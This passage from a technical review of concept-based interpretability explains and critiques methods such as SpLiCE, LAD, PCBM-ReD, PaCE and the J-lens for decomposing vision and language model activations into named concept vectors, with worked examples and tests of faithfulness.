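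The first term measures how badly the sum fits the image, and the second penalizes the coefficients in proportion to their sum. If there were only one concept, and its dot product with the image were *d*, its best coefficient would be *d* − λ, or 0 if *d* is smaller than λ. The penalty therefore lowers coefficients and removes weak concepts.

The penalty can also remove strong concepts when concepts overlap. Suppose that "wall" and "sofa" have a dot product of 0.6, and that an image has a dot product of 0.8 with wall and 0.6 with sofa. Without a penalty, the best coefficients are about 0.69 for wall and 0.19 for sofa. With λ = 0.3, they are 0.5 for wall and 0 for sofa. Sofa's dot product with the image is twice the penalty, but wall already covers most of what sofa would add. A word missing from a SpLiCE list may therefore still describe something CLIP encodes.

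Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 active concepts per image, partly because earlier research suggested that people understand explanations best with fewer than 32. In their experiments, penalties of around 0.2 to 0.3 usually left 5 to 20 concepts active. The penalty also makes the weighted sum too short, so they rescale it to length 1, add the average image vector back and rescale again. They can then compare this reconstruction with CLIP's original vector.

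Like Zhou, Sun and colleagues, they rule out negative coefficients, and they test one of the reasons for doing so. If CLIP put opposites in opposite directions, a negative amount of "day" could stand for "night". Opposite directions would have a cosine similarity of −1, but the average for 71 pairs of opposites was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it. Putting "not" in front of a word changed its vector less than replacing the word with its opposite, with similarities of 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after it. SpLiCE therefore can't report that something is absent, either with a negative coefficient or with a phrase such as "not sofa".

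Averaging the coefficients over a class can reveal what a dataset contains. The ImageNet class "monarch butterfly" scores high on "lilac flowers", and nearly half of its validation images show purple flowers. For "kimono", one of the top seven concepts is "doll", although every picture shows a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. So "doll" correctly describes CLIP's representation but not the photographs, and the same may have been true of "airplane" in VGG-16's representation of a crosswalk.

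A SpLiCE list describes a representation, so explaining a decision takes one more step. In zero-shot classification, each concept contributes its coefficient times the dot product of its concept vector with the class's text vector to the class score, apart from a rescaling that all the concepts share. This is the version of the decomposition that splits the activation vector. The rest of the score comes from the average image vector, which is not assigned to any word, and from the residual. The residual can be large, since SpLiCE's reconstructions preserve CLIP's classifications much better than they preserve its vectors.

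### When an image is a sum of words

Bhalla and colleagues state four conditions that are together meant to guarantee such a decomposition. They assume that the world generates each image from certain amounts of a large number of concepts, plus details without meaning, such as camera orientation and lighting. The conditions are:

1. Each image or text contains only a few of the concepts.
2. CLIP's vectors depend on the concepts and not on the other details.
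3. CLIP is linear in the concepts, so doubling the amount of a concept doubles its part of the vector, and the parts of different concepts add up.
4. An image and a text with the same concepts get the same vector.

The second and third conditions imply that an image's vector is a sum with one term per concept. Each term is the amount of the concept times the vector of an image that contains only that concept. The first condition makes most of the terms zero. The fourth lets a text vector replace the vector of each single-concept image. The proof also requires a fifth assumption, stated only in the appendix, that the vector for a pure concept is the text encoder's vector for its word.

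Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that the conditions hold exactly, and the gap between image and text vectors already violates the fourth. They consider linearity the most critical and test it by placing one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right quarter. If CLIP is linear, the vector of the combined picture should be close to the average of the two separate vectors. For ImageNet pictures, the best-fitting weights were close to one half (0.48 and 0.45), and the weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the combined picture's vector. For pairs of captions joined into one text, the similarity was 0.88.

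A similarity of 0.76 is well above chance. If three unrelated images had pairwise similarities of 0.3, the best weighted sum of two of them would have a similarity of only about 0.37 with the third. But at 0.76, the sum accounts for only about 58% of the squared length of the combined vector, so CLIP is approximately linear at best. The test is also easy, because the two pictures don't touch. In a photograph of a red leather sofa, the colour, material and object occupy the same pixels, and the test doesn't show whether their vectors add up too. Bhalla and colleagues find that their decompositions consist mostly of nouns and suggest that the nouns already carry the adjectives' meaning, as "lemon" implies "yellow" and "fruit". If so, a list without "yellow" doesn't mean that the colour is missing from CLIP's representation.

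### Describing vision models other than CLIP

SpLiCE works directly only on CLIP, because an ordinary classifier has no text encoder and its activation vectors are in a different space. A learned linear map can connect the two spaces. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) run the ImageNet training images through both a classifier and CLIP. If *a* is the classifier's activation vector for an image, they again use least squares to find the matrix *M* and constant vector *m* that bring *Ma* + *m* as close as possible, on average, to CLIP's vector for the same image. Any phrase can then be compared with the classifier's activations without further training.

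The map also gives concept vectors in the classifier's own space. If *t* is the text vector for "sofa", then

*t*·(*Ma* + *m*) = (*M*ᵀ*t*)·*a* + *t*·*m*

where *M*ᵀ is *M* with its rows and columns swapped. The last term is the same for every image, so *M*ᵀ*t* is a direction in the classifier's activation space that measures "sofa". In principle, such vectors could replace those that Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained on pixel labels.

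Moayeri and colleagues only allow linear maps with a constant because a more flexible function might change the meaning of the activations. These simple maps still work well. The ImageNet classes that score highest for "red food" include American lobster, and within that class, images of uncooked lobsters score lowest. On RIVAL10, a dataset with labelled attributes, the mapped vectors ranked an image with an attribute above one without it about 80% of the time. They also mapped the class weight vectors of three ImageNet classifiers into CLIP's space and had a language model turn them into captions. People judged that over 92% of the captions described the right class.

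But the map can introduce concepts that the classifier does not represent. Suppose a classifier responds to grass but has no feature for cows. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the best linear prediction of CLIP's vector from the grass feature will include some "cow", and the explanation for a picture of an empty meadow might include "cow" too. The map can also lose information, because it is fitted to predict CLIP's vector and can drop any feature of the classifier that doesn't help with that. Neither problem would show up clearly in a test on typical ImageNet pictures, where grass and cows tend to appear together.

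*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map but replaces the fixed vocabulary with descriptions generated for each image and predicted class. A language model and a vision-language model generate plausible descriptions, and CLIP measures how well each one matches. The resulting phrases are more specific, but the explanation cannot include a feature that neither model described.

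### Locating words in images to learn the classifier's own vectors

Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), described in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026), uses CLIP only to locate concepts in training images. It then learns the concept vectors from the classifier's activations, without using the map.

The method starts with a vocabulary for each class. A language model proposes 25 concepts of two or three words, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for "cat". Filters remove general words such as "object", phrases that contain the class name, and phrases whose CLIP text vectors are too similar to one another. If pictures of the class are available, the procedure favours concepts that match them according to CLIP.

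The next step is to locate each concept in the images with CLIP. CLIP's image encoder gives one vector for a whole picture, so Akash and colleagues draw a small red circle on the picture, which shifts CLIP's output towards whatever the circle surrounds. They repeat this at every position of a grid, typically 7 by 7, and measure how well each of the 49 marked pictures matches "a photo of pointy ears", which gives a map of where the ears are. The maps for all training images are stacked into a matrix *S*, with one row per position in each image and one column per concept.

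The classifier's activations at the same positions form a second matrix, *A*. Earlier methods that discover concepts by matrix factorisation write *A* as a product of coefficients and concept vectors, learn both, and leave people to name the results. LAD fixes the coefficients to CLIP's maps and learns only the matrix of concept vectors *W*:

minimise ½‖*A* − *SW*ᵀ‖², subject to *W* ≥ 0

Each column of *W* is the concept vector for one named concept. For a new image, LAD keeps *W* fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best reconstruct the classifier's activations at each position. These coefficients also give a heatmap for each concept. LAD no longer uses CLIP at this stage.

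For example, suppose the classifier has two units, with activations (4, 0) at one position and (2, 3) at another. CLIP gives "pointy ears" the values 1 and 0.5 at these positions, and "whiskers" the values 0 and 1. The concept vector for ears must be (4, 0) to match the first position. Half of that vector contributes (2, 0) at the second position, so the vector for whiskers must be the remainder, (0, 3). If a new image has activations (8, 3) at some position, LAD assigns that position a coefficient of 2 for ears and 1 for whiskers.

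Because the coefficients are fixed, learning *W* takes 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 2.6 seconds for a method that learns both parts and also matches the classifier's outputs. Generating the vocabulary adds about 15 seconds per class. The approach also works on specialised images if a suitable version of CLIP exists. For photographs of the retina, Akash and colleagues used BiomedCLIP and terms such as "bright exudate flecks", so they needed no outlines drawn by doctors.

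It is less certain that the names fit the vectors. CLIP's initial scores for the concepts are relatively uniform, and they spread out only once the coefficients come from the classifier's activations. Akash and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifier, rather than CLIP, determines which concepts matter. But the last step doesn't force the new coefficients for "pointy ears" to be high where there are ears. If CLIP's maps for two concepts are nearly the same, small errors in the maps determine which vector gets which name. A more direct check would be to compare the new coefficients with human outlines of ears on fresh images. The maps do affect which vectors LAD finds, since replacing them with learned coefficients made the explanations much worse at identifying which concepts the prediction depends on.

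LAD's percentages also differ from those in the topiary garden example. To rank concepts, LAD multiplies the size of each concept's coefficients by the length of its vector and divides by the total over all concepts. This formula doesn't include the class weight vector, so a concept can have a large share because it accounts for much of the activations, even if it adds nothing to the class score. With a linear head, one could instead average a concept's coefficients over the image and multiply the average by the dot product of its vector and the class weight vector.

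### Extracting concepts before choosing words

A vocabulary from captions or from a language model may include words for things an encoder doesn't represent and lack words for things it does. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, therefore take their concepts from the encoder. Their method, PCBM-ReD, first trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vectors for a dataset. For each component the autoencoder finds, they collect the 20 images that activate it most. A multimodal model, which accepts both pictures and text, describes these images, and a language model summarises the descriptions into ten candidate phrases. The language model then scores every candidate from 1 to 10, and only those scoring above 6 remain.

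The next step selects a subset of the phrases by repeatedly adding the one whose text vector most reduces the total error in reconstructing a sample of image vectors. It discards any phrase whose vector is an exact weighted sum of those already chosen, so the final set is linearly independent. For each image, a greedy procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit then approximates the image's vector as a weighted sum of the selected concept vectors. Gong and colleagues discard the residual and train a new linear head on this sum, so each class score is a sum of concept contributions plus a constant.

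Linear independence guarantees only that an image's coefficients are unique once the set is fixed. Two vectors that point in almost the same direction are still independent, but their coefficients depend on each other, as those of wall and sofa do.

The decompositions are also much less sparse than the explanations suggest. Gong and colleagues show the top three concepts for each prediction and describe the decomposition as using a few key concepts, but they tune the number of non-zero coefficients over a range that starts at 650. The vectors of the CLIP model they mainly use have 768 entries, so at most 768 concepts can be linearly independent. A weighted sum of 650 of them can reproduce nearly any vector, whether or not the concepts fit the input. The new classifier's average accuracy is only 0.41 percentage points below that of a linear head on CLIP's own features, but this is therefore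 weak evidence that the concept names are right. A separate experiment is more encouraging. Accuracy on three datasets was already reasonable with 50 concepts and almost levelled off at 300.

Some of the phrases look like poor fits. For ImageNet, for example, "an animal with a black-tipped tail" is among the top concepts for both a picture of a cock and one of a Tibetan terrier.

The filter can also hide a network's shortcuts from someone trying to diagnose it. The language model is instructed to give low scores to shortcuts such as unrelated backgrounds. This is sensible when building a better classifier, but if the original network recognises camels by the desert, "desert" may never enter the library. PCBM-ReD explains its own new linear head, and an analyst who wants to explain the original head should keep such concepts in the library.

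Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, also learn concepts first, but they keep the learned vectors and use words only as labels. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vectors for small patches of each image, so every concept has a location. SpLiCE can't provide locations because it decomposes a single vector for the whole image. Labeling each concept with the word whose text vector is closest works well for general concepts but fails for fine-grained ones, so they improve the labels using relations between concepts, such as "turtle shell" appearing only where "turtle" does.

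As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains, finding the fewest concepts that reproduce a vector is called sparse approximation if the library is fixed, and dictionary learning if the library is learned at the same time. A sparse autoencoder is faster than SpLiCE on each input because it computes the coefficients in a single pass instead of solving a new optimisation problem. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that these coefficients may not be the best ones for that library.

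### Libraries for language models

Concept vectors for language models have to come from a different source, because the models' middle-layer activations don't share a space with a text encoder's output. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *PaCE*, built an early large library of such vectors. They took the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts, and had GPT-4 write about 30 short scenarios for each. They ran these 1.2 million sentences through the language model and extracted one direction per word at each layer. The method resembles that of Kim and colleagues but uses generated sentences instead of photographs.

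To decompose an activation vector, PaCE solves a least-squares problem with two penalties, one on the absolute sizes of the coefficients and one on their squares. The first sets most coefficients to zero, as in SpLiCE. The second tends to share weight among similar concepts, such as "college" and "university", instead of picking one arbitrarily. A rule of this kind is needed because there are far more words than dimensions, so infinitely many combinations reproduce the same vector. The coefficients, and therefore the list of words for an activation, depend partly on the rule chosen.

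Luo and colleagues built the library to remove unwanted concepts from a model's activations. When they remove a concept, they keep the residual because it may hold information that no word in the library covers, such as grammar. Their method took 0.41 seconds for one decomposition. A greedy alternative took 0.045 seconds for 50 active concepts but 0.75 seconds for 200. Speed matters because a language model computes a new activation vector at every layer for every token (a word or word fragment).

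A more recent library needs no example sentences for individual words. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which derives one concept vector for each token in a language model's own vocabulary. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, set out the formula. At its last layer, a language model scores each token by the dot product of a fixed vector *u* with its final activations. A matrix *J* records how a small change in an earlier layer's activation vector *h* changes those final activations, averaged over many texts and over the current and later positions. Apart from a rescaling, the token's score is then

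*u*·(*Jh*) = (*J*ᵀ*u*)·*h*

so *J*ᵀ*u* is the token's concept vector at the earlier layer. This is the same algebra as for the map into CLIP's space, with the model's own later layers in place of a fitted map. It also resembles the use of gradients in Grad-CAM, except that Grad-CAM takes them for one image and the J-lens averages them over many texts. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), only effects that are coherent enough to survive this averaging can appear in the decomposition.

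With this library, researchers write an activation vector as a sparse, non-negative sum of token vectors. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly picks the token vector with the largest dot product with the current residual, refits all the coefficients so far, and computes the new residual. This takes less computation than the search in Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which refits the coefficients for every candidate before choosing one. The part of the activation vector that the chosen tokens reproduce is called the J-space component.

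The words it returns are not always informative. On one model, *A Bag of Concepts?* found that the top tokens mixed noise with grammatical terms such as "noun", "pronoun" and "Passive". The paper also tested whether the J-space component records which entity has which role, the information that distinguishes "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". Every kind of classifier recovered the roles better from a random subspace of matching size than from the J-space component. A weighted list of words doesn't include the relations between them, and in these tests the relations were mostly in the part of the representation that the list left out. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* treats J-space as a hopefully useful approximation of the space in which the model represents its thoughts.

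Single tokens are also too short for many concepts. Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" ignores the order of the words, and the sum may not represent a black hole. Gong, Huang and Wang therefore use a prompt that asks the model to remember a phrase, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris. They subtract the typical activations from the model's activations on that sentence, then average over the sentence to get the phrase's vector. To test this, they split 500 single-token words into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". The vector they derived was closest to the original word's vector in at least 98% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for the average of the pieces' vectors.

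They also let the model propose phrases for each activation, so the library no longer has to be complete in advance. On 2,400 sentences that hint at a phrase without naming it, their method with the J-lens put the right phrase among the top ten 36.6% of the time, on average over five models. An earlier method with a fixed list did so 21.7% of the time. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the success rate rose to between 80% and 99%, depending on the model and the lens, so most failures occurred because the model had not proposed the right phrase.

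The table compares these methods with Interpretable Basis Decomposition. All of them compute an explanation's coefficients by fitting a weighted sum to the vector in the last column.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Learned | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable Basis Decomposition | Pixel labels for 660 concepts | Concept vectors | Class weight vector |
| SpLiCE | 15,000 text vectors from CLIP | Nothing | CLIP's vector for an image |
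| LAD | CLIP's maps of 25 concepts per class | Concept vectors | Classifier's activations at each position |
| PCBM-ReD | CLIP's two encoders | Choice of phrases, new linear head | CLIP's vector for an image |
| PaCE | 40,000 common words | One direction per word and layer | Language model's activation vector |
| J-lens | The model's own tokens | Average effect of each layer on the last | Language model's activation vector |

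### Concepts that are not straight directions

All of these methods assume that a concept is a direction and that more of the concept means going further along it. Some quantities in language models aren't represented this way. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. The paper found that this count lies along a curve that bends through several dimensions, and that different features respond to different stretches of the curve, much as certain brain cells each respond to one location.

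A library of fixed directions can describe such a curve only piece by piece. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday on a straight line is inside the circle, where there is no day. Equal coefficients for "Monday" and "Thursday" might therefore reproduce a vector without correctly describing what it represents.

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, go further and treat a concept as a dense cluster of activation vectors, which can have any shape, instead of a direction. They find the clusters with standard software. The clusters distinguish neighbouring layers of a model from distant ones more sharply than linear measures of similarity do. This shows that the clusters capture structure that linear measures capture less clearly, but it doesn't show that most concepts are curved. In the median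 case, the clusters include only about 45% of tokens, and the rest count as noise.

Clusters also can't divide a class score into contributions, because the degrees to which an activation vector belongs to them don't add up to the vector. The curvature matters least at layers where only dot products affect the result, such as directly before a linear head or where CLIP compares an image with class names. In the middle of a language model, later layers can use the shape of the curve itself, which a sum of word vectors may not capture.

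## Testing whether a decomposition matches the network

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network computes, whether or not it looks sensible. "Hedge" and "lawn" are both sensible explanations for a topiary garden, but a reader can't tell from the words alone which one the network relies on. Researchers check decompositions against the network, but some of these checks are so weak that a library of random vectors would pass them.

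### Detecting the concept

A concept vector for "sofa" should at least distinguish sofas from other things. Zhou and colleagues measure this with average precision on a fixed validation set from Broden. They sort the examples by the classifier's output, with the most sofa-like first. At each real sofa in the list, they take the fraction of examples up to and including that point that are sofas, and then average these fractions. If there are three sofas and they come first, second and fifth, the fractions are 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87.

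For networks trained on Places365, the mean over all concepts was 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG-16, 0.784 for ResNet-18 and 0.804 for ResNet-50. The vectors are therefore less reliable in the older networks, which may partly explain why "airplane" contributed to VGG-16's prediction of "crosswalk".

Average precision also depends on how rare the concept is in the test data. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of sofas and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If there are 20 other examples for each sofa, 80% of the examples it flags are sofas. If only one example in 365 is a sofa, 18% of the examples it flags are sofas.

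Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared concepts with the 365 classes of Places365, using a version of average precision that treats every concept as if it occurred in one image in 365. They trained linear classifiers for Broden's concepts on a ResNet-18's activations for whole images. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for classes, so the concepts are usually harder for a network to detect than the classes they are supposed to explain. These scores are consistent with the 0.784 for ResNet-18, because the assumed rarity and the use of whole images both make the task harder.

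The same was true of the concepts that Interpretable Basis Decomposition selects. Each of the ten classes that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined had at least one concept among its top five that was harder to learn than the class itself, and for "kitchen" and "bathroom" all five were harder. They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. They regard this as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

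Judging by their own figures, the rule would sometimes remove the wrong concepts, because a concept can be easy to detect but have little to do with the class. For "art gallery", which scored 27.4%, the rule would keep "binder" at 42.6% and drop "painting" at 10.5%. For an indoor store, it would keep "shanties" at 72.5% and drop "shelf" at 4.2%.

Since detecting a concept doesn't show that the network uses it, the next test is how much of the class score the concepts cover.

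### How much the concepts leave out

With the residual included, the parts of a decomposition add up to the class score for any set of concept vectors, so that sum can't test whether the decomposition matches the network. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless consider each explanation faithful because it decomposes the network's own vectors and quantifies the residual.

For example, the earlier class weight vector (3, 2, 1) and the activation vector (2, 1, 1) give a score of 9. Suppose an arbitrary vector, (0, 0.6, 0.8), is named "giraffe". Its least-squares coefficient is 2 and its dot product with the activation vector is 1.4, so "giraffe" contributes 2.8, or 31% of the score. The residual contributes the other 6.2, so the contributions add up exactly to the score even though the name is meaningless.

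The size of the residual is more informative. For ResNet-50 on places, Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9% and conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the concepts in the library. They give no formula for this percentage, and it could measure at least three things. In the earlier example, wall and sofa left the residual (0, 0, 1):

| What the percentage could measure | Residual in the example |
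|---|---|
| Length of the residual, relative to the class weight vector | 27% |
| Squared length, relative to the class weight vector | 7% |
| Share of the class score for one image | 11% |

The third is the most likely, because the percentages in their explanations of single images, such as 45.97% for the topiary garden, are shares of the score. But they also describe the 65.9% as the residual's magnitude, which could mean its length. If it is a ratio of lengths, the residual has only 43% of the squared length, and the concepts account for more than half.

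A component can make up a large share of a class's score and still have little effect on the decision. The network compares the scores of different classes, so raising every score equally doesn't change its decision. If (0, 0, 9) were added to every class weight vector in the example, every score would rise by 9 and the network would make the same decisions, but the residual's share would jump from 11% to 56%. Decomposing the difference between the weight vectors of two competing classes would avoid this problem.

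Some residual is unavoidable in ResNet-50. Its final activation vector has 2,048 entries, but weighted sums of 660 concept vectors can span at most 660 dimensions, which leaves at least 1,388 that no combination of concepts can reach. ResNet-18 doesn't have this shortage because its final activation vector has only 512 entries. The missing dimensions may matter less than their number suggests, because a network's activations may hardly vary in many of them.

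The researchers use only a few concepts with positive coefficients to fit a class weight vector. Seven random vectors chosen greedily from 660 would account for only about 2% of its squared length, so the real concepts do far better than random ones if the 65.9% residual refers to length or squared length. A residual of 65.9% of the squared length would be hardly better than chance if the researchers had fitted all 660 concepts with unrestricted coefficients, because 660 random vectors fitted that way would on average account for 660/2,048, or 32%.

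Zhou and colleagues also concede that even a vast library might leave a residual, because a network may use visual features that match no human concept. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, respond to this problem by building a small model of the part that has no labels. Their method works in two stages:

1. It predicts the network's chosen class from human labels that record which objects and parts are in the image. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero.
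2. It keeps those weights fixed and adds a few unlabelled directions from the activation vector, chosen to improve the match with the network.

The order matters because a single joint fit could copy the network's linear head without using the labels. Unlike Interpretable Basis Decomposition, the method allows negative weights, so the presence of sky can lower the score for a shop or restaurant.

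Ramaswamy and colleagues measure success by how often the explanation predicts the same class as the network. For an upper bound, they retrain a linear head on the full activation vectors of the same images. When the task was to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, six labels (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) matched 95.7% of a ResNet-18's predictions, compared with an upper bound of 97.7%. With 16 groups of scenes, labels alone matched only 46.2%, compared with an upper bound of 78.0%. Adding eight unlabelled directions raised the match to over 75%.

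The 46.2% was also spread very unevenly across the 16 groups. Labels reproduced 99.0% of the predictions for homes and hotels but none for seven other groups, possibly because the labelled collection contains many more pictures of homes than of most other scenes.

A linear head with 16 classes never needs more than 16 directions, so eight is only half the maximum. However, people can inspect the directions. In a version with four, the images that most activated one direction showed castle-like buildings, and one end of another corresponded to people eating. An analyst could label such concepts and add them to the library. The directions also helped to explain 14 finer classifiers built on the same network, where they did much better than a random projection but not as well as directions learned for each classifier.

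ELUDE also gives some independent support to the decompositions of Zhou and colleagues. With the same 660 concepts, the two methods tended to agree on the most important positive ones, such as "stage" and "seat" for an auditorium and "grille door" for a jail cell. One method starts from the network's weights and the other from labels on images, so they would be unlikely to agree if the concept vectors were arbitrary. (ELUDE cites the 65.9% as the share that the earlier method explains, but it is the share left unexplained.)

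### Discarding the residual

Another test is to discard the residual, give the rest of the network only the weighted sum of concepts, and see whether its predictions change. Bhalla and colleagues do this for SpLiCE, which describes an image with a short list of words. With 20 to 35 words per image, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy changed little on most datasets:

| Dataset | Original CLIP vector | SpLiCE reconstruction |
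|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC2007 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

But the reconstructions had a low cosine similarity to CLIP's original vectors. Bhalla and colleagues compared their 15,000 words with 15,000 random vectors, and the words were often no better by this measure but much better on zero-shot accuracy.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE captures the meaning in CLIP's vectors and leaves out parts without meaning. This may be partly right, but the accuracy test can't establish it. Zero-shot classification uses only one dot product per class. STL10 has ten classes, so at most ten of the 512 dimensions affect the result. Everything in the other dimensions, meaningful or not, could be lost without changing the accuracy.

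Some of the lost information is clearly meaningful, since adding the class names to the vocabulary recovered details about species that CLIP had encoded. With 512 words per image, the reconstructions matched CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 55.2%. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because 512 vectors can reproduce much of a 512-dimensional vector even if the words are wrong.

The method can also fail on networks other than CLIP. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) wanted to test whether erasing concepts from several classifiers changed their predictions. They used linear maps to take each activation vector into CLIP's space and back. For two VGG19 networks, decomposing and rebuilding the vector with SpLiCE often changed the prediction before they erased anything. This often left no usable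 images, so they dropped SpLiCE for both networks.

Canizales and colleagues kept two other erasure methods for those networks. Both use the same maps, which suggests that the sparse decomposition caused the failures. These were serious because each network had only ten classes to distinguish. But the vocabulary had only 200 concepts, compared with SpLiCE's usual 15,000, and a larger one might have worked better. Whatever the cause, if rebuilding the vector already changes the prediction, a change after erasure can't show whether the erased concept mattered.

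LAD, which uses CLIP's maps to learn concept vectors from a classifier's activations, does better on this test. Akash and colleagues report that predictions from the reconstructed activations match the original predictions at a rate of 1.000 on both ImageNet and Places365.

However, this agreement is easy to achieve. If a linear head classifies two activation vectors as "cat", it also classifies their average as "cat", because each class's score for the average is the average of its two scores. LAD learns separate concept vectors for each class. Even a method that ignored the image and always returned the average cat vector would match the network on every image the network classifies as a cat, so it is unsurprising that the competing methods also scored between 0.976 and 0.998 on ImageNet.

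### Inserting and deleting concepts

A harder test is to change the concepts and see whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. Akash and colleagues measure how well the prediction recovers as they add the most important concepts (the insertion score) and how much it deteriorates as they remove them (the deletion score). Higher is better for both, since high scores suggest that the top concepts are sufficient for the prediction (insertion) and necessary for it (deletion).

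They define the scores only in words, but scores of this kind usually summarise a curve. Suppose an explanation has four concepts, and removing them one by one, most important first, reduces accuracy from 1 to 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If we plot accuracy against the fraction of concepts removed and join the points, the area under the curve is 0.35. The deletion score could then be the area above the curve, 0.65. Removing the most important concepts last would make accuracy fall later and so lower the score.

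Akash and colleagues compare LAD with ICE, CRAFT and FACE, three methods that discover concepts by matrix factorisation and leave them unnamed. They test a ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50 on 364 Places365 classes, using the same number of concepts for each method.

| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Places365 insertion | Places365 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
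| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

LAD has the highest insertion scores, and FACE has the highest deletion scores. FACE trains its concepts to reproduce the classifier's outputs as well as its activations, so they can include any direction that affects the decision. Akash and colleagues regard LAD's lower deletion scores as a trade-off for having named concepts. Deletion is the more informative test because insertion scores are high for every method and differ less between methods.

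The ranking also depends on the network. On ResNeXt-50, FACE had a deletion score of 0.961 and LAD 0.867, but on MobileNetV3, a small network, LAD scored 0.946 and FACE 0.781. On photographs of the retina, LAD scored 0.954 and FACE 0.863. Akash and colleagues attribute the retina result to the signs of eye disease being small and localised, so that removing a concept that covers one of them removes most of the evidence.

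For photographs of skin lesions, LAD again had the best deletion score, but it was only 0.418. In the maps, LAD's concepts mostly covered the edge of the lesion and the surrounding skin, while the classifier seems to have relied more on the texture inside, which explains the weak score. Only the deletion test revealed this weakness, since agreement was 1.000 and the insertion score was 0.980.

LAD's score also depends on the number of concepts per class. On ImageNet, the deletion score rose from 0.860 with 10 concepts to 0.902 with 25, 0.953 with 50 and 0.956 with 100. Akash and colleagues attribute the increase to a more expressive set of vectors. But the error in reconstructing the activations was slightly larger with 50 concepts than with 10, so a better fit can't be the whole explanation.

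Part of the rise could come from how the score is calculated. Suppose removing the single most important concept always destroys the prediction. With 10 concepts, the area above the curve would be 0.95, because the drop spans the first tenth of the horizontal axis. With 100 concepts it would be 0.995, although the explanation is no better. If the published scores are areas of this kind, they are comparable only between explanations with the same number of concepts.

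When Akash and colleagues replaced LAD's fixed CLIP maps with maps learned without words, the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The insertion score fell only from 0.973 to 0.942, and the agreement did not change. They conclude that language determines which concepts the method finds, rather than only labeling them afterwards.

The experiment shows only that this particular method finds better vectors with fixed maps from CLIP than without them. FACE and CRAFT reached deletion scores of 0.939 and 0.808 without any words, so language is not necessary for a high score. The experiment also removes the words and the fixed maps together, so the benefit might come from any fixed maps that distinguish regions of the image, even if the phrases used to produce them were wrong.

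### Whether the names matter

Swapping the names "pointy ears" and "whiskers" throughout a finished LAD explanation would not change the residual, the reconstruction, or the insertion and deletion scores, because these calculations use only the vectors. These measures can show that a vector matters to the network, but not that it has the right name.

This problem arose in practice when Akash and colleagues tested LAD on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. LAD's agreement and insertion score were both 0.98, about as good as for ordinary convolutional networks. But the maps showed that the concept names didn't fit. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. The deletion score was 0.02, but this is hard to interpret because the final layer uses a separate summary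 vector, which the deletion leaves intact.

A better control would be to repeat the whole procedure but give LAD random phrases or the phrases for a different class. CLIP would still produce a map for each phrase. The meaning of the phrases would matter if the deletion score fell towards 0.5, but would have little to do with the result if the score stayed near 0.9. Akash and colleagues report no such control in the paper or its supplement.

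SpLiCE's evaluation uses random vectors as a related control, but this comparison tests something different. It shows that vectors from CLIP's text encoder preserve zero-shot accuracy better than arbitrary directions do, which is expected because the class vectors come from the same encoder. Vectors for random words would be a stricter comparison, since they would have the general properties of text vectors without being chosen to describe images.

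Bhalla and colleagues also test the names more directly by comparing SpLiCE's words with the words in human captions of the same images. Allowing negative coefficients brought the reconstruction slightly closer to CLIP's vector but made the words match the captions less well. Many of the negative concepts were things not in the picture.

Concept names can be misleading even in a network designed around them. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as the colours of a bird's parts, and then computes the class from those predictions alone. In ELUDE, Ramaswamy and colleagues examined such a model with 112 concepts for 200 types of bird. Human labels for the same concepts reproduced only 29.4% of its predictions, slightly more than the 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet-18. In their 2023 study, however, Ramaswamy and colleagues matched 89.3% of a bottleneck model's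 predictions by retraining its last layer.

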